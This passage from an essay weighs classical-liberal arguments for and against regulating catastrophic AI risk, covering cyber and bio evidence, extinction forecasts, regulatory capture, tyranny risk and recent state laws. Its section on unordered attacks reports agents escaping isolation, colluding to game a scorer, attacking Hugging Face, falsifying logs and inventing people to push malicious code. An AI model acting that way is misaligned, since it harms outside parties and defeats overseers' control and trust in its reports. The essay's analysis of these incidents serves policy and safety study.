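A bomb also can't act by itself. a16z published an earlier essay arguing that AI is a computer program that people own and control, not killer software that will spring to life. The breaches by AI agents in 2026 are evidence against the claim that people control it, though they don't show that any agent wanted to kill people. Soares and Yudkowsky point out on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies site that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders know that nobody wins a nuclear war. That kind of restraint wouldn't protect anyone from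 an AI that could attack without its owner's permission.

### Which AI systems a libertarian could ban

The four approaches to private weapons lead to different AI policies:

| Approach | General model that its developer can control | Model specialised in designing deadly pathogens | Superintelligence that nobody can control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block and Block: ban weapons that nobody can use purely in defence | No ban | Ban if it counts as a weapon | Ban only if it counts as a weapon |
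| Fegley and Dominiak: allow force only against an attack or a broken agreement | No ban | No ban on owning it | No ban until an attack is imminent |
| Mises Wire: require consent from everyone it seriously endangers | No ban if the danger is very small | Ban without consent | Ban without consent |
| Bleeding Heart Libertarians: compare costs and benefits | Depends on the model's uses and dangers | Ban unless its medical benefits are greater | Ban unless the danger is very small |

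The specialised pathogen model is the clearest candidate for a ban under Block and Block's test, but its purpose matters. A vaccine company might use it as part of a virus laboratory, which Block and Block would allow. If someone sold it to the public for making viruses deadlier, it would have no defensive use, because nobody can infect an attacker with a contagious disease without endangering his neighbours. But the model produces only a design, which someone still has to turn into a virus. A strict libertarian might therefore treat the model as an ingredient of a weapon and wait to intervene until a customer started to assemble the rest.

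A general model might design the same virus for anyone who asked, yet it would escape the ban because it also has harmless uses, such as helping people with their taxes, even though those uses would not make the virus less deadly. Block and Block's treatment of the art collector, who may keep the casing without the explosive, suggests a better rule, under which a developer could sell a general model if it lacked the ability to design plagues. Mill's reasoning about poisons leads to much the same rule, and has the same weakness when anyone can download the model.

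Superintelligence is the hardest case for their test. Companies want to build it to make money and cure diseases, not to kill people, so it might not count as a weapon, just as a nuclear power station doesn't. If that were enough to exempt it, the law would confiscate a collector's bomb that would probably never explode but let a company build a superintelligence that would probably kill everyone. Few people would accept this, or a power station that was likely to destroy the country. The exemption for power stations and aircraft is plausible only because they rarely kill bystanders. A libertarian who wants to ban superintelligence but allow power stations therefore has to estimate how likely each is to cause a disaster.

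## How strong the evidence of danger is, and how strong it must be

Almost every argument for restraining AI developers depends partly on how likely a disaster is. By the end of 2026, there was strong evidence that AI systems could break into well-defended computers. The evidence that they could help a novice make a biological weapon was weaker, and estimates of the chance of extinction were still based mostly on judgement.

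### Breaking into computers

In September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test it built an attack on a hardened web browser, and when the browser opened a file, the attack ran commands on the computer.

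OpenAI has a commercial reason to describe its models as powerful, so outside tests are more persuasive. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, told Astra and a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, to take over a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network had strong security, and its designers had not planted a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for Astra and 12 out of 12 for the newer version.

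The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error let the models start closer to their target than AISI intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who warned that the results do not prove that AI "can reliably compromise any hardened organization today". But a typical successful run with the newer model cost only $168, and an attacker with a bigger budget or better tools might do more than the models did alone.

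AI models' cyber capabilities have advanced quickly. In April 2026 AISI reported the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and two later models exceeded that trend.

Safeguards reduce the danger from models that a developer controls. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyber tasks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But safeguards on open-weight models are easy to remove, and AISI found that one such model was four to seven months behind the frontier. If that gap persists, anyone may be able to download a model with Astra's abilities by about April 2027.

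Attackers are already using AI. In November 2026 the European Commission temporarily shut down several applications during what it called "an AI generated cyber campaign", and Canada disclosed a breach of the system it uses for export permits, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Canadian Government Detects Suspected AI-Assisted Cyberattack, Warns Some Services May Go Offline* (2026) adds that the British prime minister blamed AI tools for an attack that disrupted his government's welfare department. Canada did not say who the attackers were or whether they had stolen anything. The known damage from these attacks is far below the $5 trillion that Ball imagines.

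### Attacks that nobody ordered

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began with a test of how well OpenAI's agents could exploit software flaws. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and many of the messages discussed how to fool the program that scored their work. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring worked, even though they acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

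METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential information from what they published. They also had to use AI tools that they called "often-unreliable" to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Still, OpenAI does not dispute that its agents carried out the attack.

AISI had a similar surprise in its own tests that month. Its *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had given the agents open internet access and turned off some of their safeguards, and it could not tell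 when, if ever, they had recognised that their targets were real.

These incidents support part of Soares and Yudkowsky's case, because the agents pursued their goals in ways nobody intended and at least one deceived people to do it. But the agents were trying to complete tests, and there is no sign that they sought power for its own sake. Training may also correct the behaviour. When OpenAI set traps modelled on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into forbidden systems in 56 per cent of tests and Astra did so in none. This result is encouraging, but a model that recognised the trap might behave well only during testing.

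### Help with biological weapons

AISI reports that the best models now do far better than people with PhDs on written biology questions, but that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" to match a researcher's help in the laboratory. Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. In the company's own trial, people who used the model wrote plans that scored about two and a half times as high as plans written with only the internet.

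Even with a good plan, a novice may lack the practical skill to carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt a set of tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the leading AI models of mid-2025, including Claude Opus 4, with safety filters off. The other half had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

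The trial is weaker evidence of safety than those figures suggest, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. Suppose someone initially thought a doubling and no effect were equally likely. With a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a negative result should lower their belief in the doubling only from 50 per cent to about 40 per cent. A later analysis of all the tasks combined put the likely effect at 1.4 times the success rate, but the data were compatible with anything from a small reduction to a 2.6-fold increase.

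The trial also gave participants a laboratory and materials, which a terrorist would have to find. Because it tested novices using models that were more than a year old by the end of 2026, it can't show how much a newer model would help a trained biologist. Ball's case for acting against misuse therefore has better support for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, though a biological attack could kill far more people.

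### Estimates of extinction

The 0.38 per cent figure that Soares's reader used to calculate AI companies' bill comes from *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023), which reports the results of a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. The figure is the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 among superforecasters, who have excellent records on shorter-range questions. The median among the tournament's AI experts was 3 per cent, about eight times as high. The two groups debated for months and hardly changed each other's minds.

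Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes that bad. Only about 15 per cent of those invited responded, and worried researchers may have been more willing to reply. The 5 per cent figure also covers outcomes other than extinction, so it isn't directly comparable with the tournament's figures.

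Both sets of estimates predate the agents' attacks of 2026. The superforecasters have also underestimated the speed of AI progress. Their median forecast for AI's first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, while the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. This is a reason to expect powerful AI sooner than the superforecasters did, but it doesn't show that powerful AI will kill people.

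All these estimates are better than one frightened or optimistic person's guess, but they summarise opinions. They will not satisfy a classical liberal who requires measured frequencies before accepting a law.

### What each standard requires

Classical liberals disagree about how much evidence the state needs before it may use force. The table applies four standards to the evidence from 2026:

| Standard | Misuse | Agents escaping from tests | Extinction |
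|---|---|---|---|
| Mill: a definite risk to others | Met for cyberattacks, probably met for biology | Met | Met if the chance is serious |
| Nozick: a high enough probability, with no further wrong decision by the person restrained | Unclear, because the attacker makes the decision | Met for badly contained tests | Depends on the odds |
| Expected cost | Met for cheap precautions | Met for cheap precautions | Met for some precautions, disputed for a halt |
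| Actual harm or an immediate threat | Met by the attacks so far, but not by a possible catastrophe | Met after a breach | Not met until it is probably too late |

Mill's standard is the easiest to meet because it only permits society to consider interfering. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38 per cent risk of extinction could agree that the risk is a proper matter for law and still reject most laws meant to reduce it.

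Nozick never said what probability was "high enough", but a 2.5 per cent chance of warlike damage was enough in his roulette-wheel example. The AI experts' 3 per cent is just above that and the superforecasters' figure is well below it. Extinction is far worse than most wars, so a smaller chance might justify force. But the estimates cover every AI system built before 2100. If 30 training runs shared the experts' 3 per cent equally, each would carry a risk of about 0.1 per cent, and Nozick would ask whether that was enough to stop any particular run.

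An expected-cost test gives different answers for a halt and for a precaution. Jones's planner, who weighs a one-time risk from AI against faster growth, would take a 0.38 per cent risk under every assumption in his table, where the lowest limit is 1.9 per cent. The planner would refuse a 3 per cent risk if γ were 3 but accept it if γ were 2. So these estimates don't clearly justify giving up AI. But a 0.38 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to about 30 million expected deaths. A safety rule that removed one hundredth of the danger would save about 300,000 lives on average. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $3 trillion, so the rule would pass the test if it cost less than that.

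A libertarian who requires actual harm before the state intervenes could let it make OpenAI compensate Hugging Face and punish the people who attacked Canada's government. He could not use either case to justify stopping a different developer from training a new model.

### Who has to prove the danger

Classical liberals, including Broughel, normally put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use force. But that doesn't settle how much proof is required. The state could have to make the case against a developer, yet need less certainty than it needs to imprison someone for murder.

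Criminal courts demand strong proof because punishing an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go. If it is ten times as bad, a court should convict only when the chance of guilt is above 10 in 11, or about 91 per cent. When the danger is a catastrophe, failing to act is the worse error. If failing to stop a dangerous project is 1,000 times as bad as stopping a safe one, the state should act when the chance of disaster is above 1 in 1,001. Officials could abuse this calculation by exaggerating the harm, so a liberal would want a court or legislature to examine their figures.

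Waiting for better evidence makes sense if a clear warning is likely to come in time. Suppose the safety rule that saves $3 trillion on average costs $1 trillion. The danger is probably not real, so waiting will almost certainly save the $1 trillion. But if no warning comes in time, waiting gives up the rule's whole benefit. Waiting is better only if the chance of a timely warning is above about two in three. Broughel expects such a warning but doesn't say how confident he is.

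The events of 2026 partly support him, since agents broke into real systems and people found out before anyone died. One investigator of the Hugging Face attack called it "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, but added that it "might be the last one we get". METR found that the agents had studied how to alter or delete the records of their own actions, and had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. More capable agents might hide a future attack entirely.

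OpenAI applied a very cautious standard to its own model, Astra. In August 2026, before it had decided that Astra was Critical, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not "rule out" that the model had reached that level. It then delayed parts of Astra's development while it improved its safeguards. A company may be as careful as it likes with its own product, but a law that used this standard would reverse the presumption of liberty, because nobody can prove that a new technology will never cause a disaster.

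OpenAI had alarming test results, which most inventors do not. A classical liberal could ask the state to produce specific evidence of that kind first, and then ask the developer to show that its safeguards are good enough. The developer knows its system best, so it can answer more easily than officials can investigate. Strict libertarians would still object, because this places a burden on someone who has harmed nobody.

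### When Pascal's mugging applies

Broughel's warning about Pascal's mugging doesn't apply to cyber misuse, where models have repeatedly succeeded in tests and attackers are already at work. It is also a weak reply to forecasters' estimate of a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction by 2100. Spread evenly over the years, that is about a 1 in 20,000 chance of death a year for each person. Roughly 40,000 Americans, or about 1 in 8,500, die on the roads each year, and few people think road safety laws rely on fantastically small odds. Officials count road deaths, whereas the extinction forecasters may be badly wrong, so a sceptic has better grounds for questioning the evidence behind their estimate than for dismissing it as too small.

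The objection becomes much stronger when a law targets a tiny part of the danger. Suppose a university project contributes a millionth of the 0.38 per cent risk. Across eight billion people, that still amounts to about 30 expected deaths, valued at $300 million. Officials could use that figure to justify closing the project, even though nobody could measure so small a contribution or show that it existed.

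## Whether state action would reduce the danger or add to it

Someone can accept that AI might kill millions and still oppose state action, because the state might fail to prevent the disaster or might cause another one. Most of the classical-liberal arguments about how governments go wrong apply even when the danger is real.

### What officials don't know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek gives the example of tin becoming scarcer. Its price rises and users economise, though hardly any of them know why. A planner could not instruct them as well, because he would have to know what each user could do without. Weil's doubt that Congress knows how to make AI safe is a version of the same argument.

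Officials are also bad at forecasting technology. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. It also cites the International Energy Agency, which predicted for over a decade that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, while the industry grew by about 25 per cent a year. An agency that underestimated AI's growth in the same way would regulate too little, so bad forecasts don't always lead to excessive rules.

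Hayek's argument that prices convey knowledge officials lack is weaker for catastrophic risk than for goods such as tin. The price of tin carries information because people who use tin have to pay for it. Developers don't pay for the risk of killing strangers, so no price reflects how dangerous their systems are. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek accepted laws that ban poisonous substances or require precautions in their use. His argument is stronger against detailed instructions for building a safe model than against a cap on computation. Officials can enforce a cap without understanding the model, though they still have to decide where to set it.

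Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare to regulate AI but not to regulate it much yet. Governments would hire experts, gather information and create flexible legal powers, and spend "an almost unlimited amount of money" on this if necessary. That would reduce officials' ignorance, but an agency with a huge budget and unused powers would have a strong incentive to find reasons to use them.

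### Who shapes the rules

Buchanan's warning about self-interested officials is central to public-choice theory, which applies economics to politics. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them, and that it mainly benefits them. Suppose a licensing rule keeps start-ups out and earns three large AI companies an extra $1 billion a year each, while costing 300 million customers $15 each. The customers lose $4.5 billion in total, but none of them will hire a lobbyist over $15, while each company could profitably spend hundreds of millions of dollars lobbying for the rule.

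Even a rule that treats all companies alike can protect large ones from competition. If safety tests cost $20 million, Anthropic could easily afford them, but a start-up worth $50 million would lose 40 per cent of its value.

Sincere campaigners can make it easier to pass rules that shut out competitors. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both benefited from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason for the laws, and the bootleggers made money from them. People who campaign for AI regulation because they fear extinction might similarly help the largest developers shut out their rivals.

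However, the same theory predicts that companies will block rules that would cost them a lot, such as a tax on catastrophic risk. The people in danger are as scattered as the customers, and future generations can't vote. Industry lobbying may therefore lead a legislature to do too little about catastrophic risk, or nothing at all, as well as to protect companies too much from competition.

### Powers that outlast the emergency

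The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the American government grows during wars and depressions and afterwards shrinks only part of the way back. Federal spending was about 2 per cent of national output before the First World War, reached roughly a quarter in 1919, and settled at about 3 per cent in the late 1920s. Higgs thought spending figures understated the change, because laws and precedents remain available after spending falls. In 1933, for example, Franklin Roosevelt closed the country's banks under a 1917 law on trading with the enemy.

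Emergency powers over AI might last even longer than wartime powers, because a war eventually ends, while nobody can announce that AI has permanently stopped being dangerous. An expiry date for these powers would help only if legislators let them expire.

Yet an AI disaster would also be the kind of crisis Higgs describes. A modest law that halved the chance of disaster would halve the chance of the emergency powers that would follow. This is part of the appeal of Ball's plan to define a narrow role for the state early. Higgs's evidence supports the plan only if the early law stays modest.

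### A tyranny that never ends

In *The totalitarian threat*, the libertarian economist Bryan Caplan (2008) treats a lasting world tyranny as a global catastrophe in its own right. In a passage he reproduced on Econlib (2008), he guesses that a totalitarian world government has a 5 per cent chance of emerging in the next thousand years and lasting at least a thousand. He fears that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the excuse for creating one.

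Past totalitarian regimes did not last long. As Caplan noted on Econlib (2005), the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Mao's successors let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives. A world state might last longer because its subjects would have nowhere to flee and no freer country to envy. In his chapter, Caplan puts the chance of lasting tyranny at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, but 25 per cent if it falls to one.

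These numbers are guesses, as Caplan acknowledges, but if they are roughly right, some AI policies are much riskier than others. A law requiring American companies to test their models leaves the number of countries unchanged, while an international body that could order the destruction of data centres would be a step, though perhaps a small one, towards a single world authority.

Caplan also thought that the dangers he was comparing with tyranny were tiny. In 2008 only nuclear war made him hesitate, and he doubted that AI was a greater threat to anyone's life than air travel. Someone who thinks AI has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe can share his fear of world government and still reach a different conclusion.

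### Technologies that may require strong prevention

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (useful) or grey (moderately harmful). A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it, and it could not be uninvented.

In Bostrom's main example, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city even if certain to be caught. Among eight billion people, that is more than 8,000 attackers whom punishment would not deter, so the state would have to stop them beforehand.

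Bostrom says this might require everyone to wear a necklace with cameras and microphones, AI to watch the recordings, and officials to intervene when someone does something suspicious. At $140 a person, watching the whole world would cost about $1 trillion a year. He thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If there were 8,000 plotters, that would mean jailing 800,000 innocent people.

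Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that no technology we might discover would destroy civilization by default, though he doesn't claim that one exists. He calls the surveillance system that might protect against such a technology "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that building it is risky even if nobody means to use it that way. But it would take years to build, and a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning. He also suggests that starting carefully in calm times might prevent a worse system from being built in a panic.

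A government can still restrict the specialised chips used for frontier AI without watching everybody, which it could not do if the technology needed only common materials such as glass and metal. Better algorithms could change that. A liberal can therefore favour narrow controls now, while they can still work, or oppose them because he expects them to expand as the technology improves.

Doing nothing could also end liberty. No constitution would bind an AI system that escaped human control and seized power, or the dominant company that Compact warns about, if that company's AI could defeat the police and the army. Nozick imagined his minimal state growing out of a private protection agency that became stronger than its rivals. A company that won the AI race might become a state in a similar way, but without the limits Nozick placed on his. Someone who fears concentrated power has to consider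 how likely each path to it is.

### Reactors, bomb materials and viruses

Nuclear power shows how much harm excessive caution can do. Our World in Data estimates that coal kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, whereas nuclear power kills about 0.03, including the deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. A large reactor generates about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so one that replaces coal saves roughly 200 lives a year. Winter and Bullock think that by making nuclear power so expensive, regulation has probably caused hundreds of thousands of premature deaths from air pollution. People blame regulators for a meltdown but rarely for deaths from coal smoke, which encourages regulators to be too strict.

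But no reactor accident could kill everyone, so the worst result of lax regulation was much less bad than it might be for AI.

Controls on bomb materials have a better record. A nuclear weapon requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are hard to produce. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. In 2019 Bostrom counted nine, and no private group is believed to have had a nuclear weapon. Treaties may deserve only part of the credit, as Thierer argues, because bombs are so expensive. Still, inspectors concentrated on reactors and enrichment plants and did not need to watch people in their homes.

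Governments built the bombs, however. After the physicist Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned Roosevelt that a nuclear weapon was possible, the United States developed the weapon and used it on Japanese cities. Many of the scientists later wanted international control, but as Bostrom notes, they had little influence. Officials who become convinced that AI is dangerous might also decide that they need it.

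Limits on pathogen research have had mixed results. After letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, Congress tightened the rules for laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) found that research on these germs then produced only a fifth to a half as many papers per dollar as before. Nobody knows how many attacks the rules prevented. The FBI concluded that the letters came from a scientist at an American army laboratory, and a leak from a Soviet military plant in 1979 killed at least 66 people. Rules that applied only to private laboratories would have covered neither case.

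In 2014 the American government paused funding for experiments that could make influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous. It ended the pause in 2017 and began reviewing each project instead. Bostrom recommends other narrow measures, including background checks for some laboratory workers and limiting the supply of DNA to a few closely monitored suppliers. These would burden far fewer people than the camera surveillance he describes.

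### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 the American government showed how it might treat an AI capability it wanted, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In late 2025 the Department of War told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but still refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, partly because it thought Claude was not reliable enough.

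On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which the law defines as a risk of sabotage by an adversary, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Congress passed that Act in 1950 for the Korean War, so the threat fits Higgs's account of emergency powers. The court pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat the same company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

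After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with the company. Five days later, a senior official at the department emailed Anthropic about a new contract, writing that "we are very close here". The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, the model the company had held back.

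In August the court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and denied it due process. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate ban. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* says this ban rested on a broader law, which covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the ban applies to the department and to contractors' work for it, but not to the whole federal government.

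The case was still open in November. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and the government opposed the request (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

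The Pentagon was entitled to choose another supplier, and an army has good reason to want tools that won't refuse orders. But Hegseth tried to stop military contractors from dealing with Anthropic even on work unrelated to the military. This supports Ball's fear in Hyperdimensional that the national-security agencies will try to control frontier AI. Bostrom's preventive policing would also require mass surveillance, one of the uses in dispute.

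Hegseth did not need an AI safety law to act against Anthropic, so rejecting one would not have protected the company. A new law could make matters worse if it let officials who wanted a company's models withdraw its licence. The dispute is therefore a good reason to keep a safety regulator independent of the military and answerable to the courts, but a weaker reason not to have one at all.

### How much added risk of tyranny is too much

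Suppose regulation cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe from 2 per cent to 1 per cent but adds a chance q of lasting tyranny. Let r be how bad the tyranny would be compared with the catastrophe. Regulation then does more harm than good if

q × r > 1%

| Badness of tyranny compared with catastrophe (r) | Added chance of tyranny above which regulation is worse |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 10% |
| One fifth | 5% |
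| Half | 2% |
| Equal | 1% |
| Twice | 0.5% |

A person can estimate r by asking himself the highest chance of being killed he would accept to escape the tyranny. If his answer is 1 in 5, he thinks living under it is a fifth as bad as dying. When the catastrophe is extinction, r is then one fifth, and regulation is worthwhile unless it raises the chance of tyranny by more than 5 percentage points.

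A smaller catastrophe changes the answer. Bostrom counts the death of 15 per cent of humanity as enough to devastate civilisation. If everyone thinks living under a tyranny is a fifth as bad as death, the tyranny is as bad as the death of 20 per cent of humanity, and so worse than this catastrophe. In this case r is 1.33, and an added 0.75 per cent chance of tyranny would reverse the conclusion. Both calculations leave out future generations. Including them makes extinction look worse, but it also makes a thousand-year tyranny look worse than a disaster from which people recover.

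Caplan's guesses give a rough value for q. If an AI treaty made a single world state 5 percentage points more likely, it would add about 1.2 percentage points to the chance of lasting tyranny. That increase would be too large if the treaty guarded only against the smaller catastrophe, but acceptable if the treaty halved a 2 per cent chance of extinction. A domestic law that left the number of countries unchanged would add much less.

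The limit on q is higher if regulation also makes tyranny by a company or an AI system less likely. If regulation lowers the probability of such tyranny by half a percentage point, the limit for the smaller catastrophe rises from 0.75 to 1.25 per cent, and the treaty falls just within the limit.

All these figures assume that regulation works. If officials' ignorance and industry lobbying kept regulation from cutting the danger any further than from 2 per cent to 1.8 per cent, the limit for extinction would fall from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, and the treaty would fail even in that case. Doubts that officials can reduce the danger therefore strengthen the argument of those who fear tyranny, because an ineffective law justifies very little added risk.

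A follower of Nozick would not decide the matter by this calculation. Under Nozick's principle about later wrong decisions, a law that violated nobody's rights would not become wrong merely because a future president might abuse it. But the follower would object to jailing a hundred innocent people to stop one plotter, even if the calculation favoured it. Nozick left open whether rights may ever be violated to prevent what he called "catastrophic moral horror".

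## How the laws of 2025 and 2026 fare by classical-liberal tests

By December 2026, three American states had passed laws on catastrophic AI risk, the European Union could enforce its own rules, and the White House was relying on voluntary agreements. A classical liberal who thinks the state may act against such risk can still reject a badly made law, and the tradition suggests four tests for judging one.

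A rule should be general, so that officials can't aim it at one company, and known in advance, so that every company can learn what it requires before acting. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek allowed a law to single out a class of people if those inside and outside the class would both accept the distinction. A rule should target harm to others, as Mill required. It should be the least restrictive measure that works, which is why Mill preferred a register of poison buyers to a ban. It should also leave officials little discretion, because they may use that discretion against companies they dislike.

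These tests can conflict. A limit on computation leaves almost nothing to an official's judgement, but it treats a harmless large model like a dangerous one. A rule that covered only dangerous models would avoid this problem, but someone would have to judge which models are dangerous.

### Publishing a safety plan

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). The law also forbids materially false statements about these risks, and even a defender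 of the minimal state might accept that ban as a rule against fraud.

The statute reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded human control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A hacker who directed the model step by step would seem to fall outside this definition, although Ball worries about this kind of attacker.

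SB 53 does well on generality and on limiting official discretion. A developer can measure its own computation and revenue, and no official has to approve its plan or its model. Ball, who had opposed an earlier California bill, credited the drafters with some restraint. But the revenue threshold spares small companies, which lawsuits deter least.

The law also lets developers choose their own standard of safety. A company that openly accepted a 5 per cent chance of extinction could apparently comply by publishing a plan that said so and following it. Disclosure is more useful against misuse, because customers, insurers and courts can compare one company's safeguards with another's. The fines are small, at most $1 million per violation. If a company had promised a precaution that costs $20 million, it might save money by breaking the promise, unless it feared for its reputation or expected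 many separate fines.

SB 53 sets up CalCompute, a public computing cluster for start-ups and researchers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. This part of the law has nothing to do with preventing harm, and Friedman would have asked why these users could not pay for their own computers.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. California gives them 15 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The shorter deadline adds little burden and could matter a great deal if an escaped AI agent is still breaking into hospital computer systems. Neither deadline would help if the first serious incident killed everyone.

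### Who audits the developer

Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, adopts the 72-hour deadline and adds yearly independent audits of large developers from January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits. Illinois also makes developers screen auditors for conflicts of interest and give employees an anonymous way to report problems. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that a developer can satisfy the transparency rules with the "system card" that many companies already publish, so some of the paperwork should take little extra work.

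The auditors check whether a developer has complied with the law's requirements for its safety plan, so they can catch a company that promised to secure its test systems and didn't. This is an improvement on disclosure alone. The auditors don't decide how much risk of extinction the plan may accept.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, and the RAISE Act also bars private lawsuits, as Wilson Sonsini reports. This protects developers from opportunistic claims, but it lets one elected official decide whether to pursue a violation. Someone who trusts courts more than officials might prefer the liability bills, which would let victims sue.

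Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, concerned auditors. SB 813 resembled Ball's plan for private inspectors. As introduced, it would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct.

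In *Capitalism and Freedom*, Friedman distinguished registering the members of an occupation, certifying their competence, and requiring a licence to work in it. He thought registration the easiest to justify and licensing the hardest. AB 1405 is close to registration, because it would record who the auditors were without limiting their number. SB 813 is a form of certification that developers could decline. Its weakness, as in Ball's plan, is the protection from lawsuits.

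### The European Commission's powers

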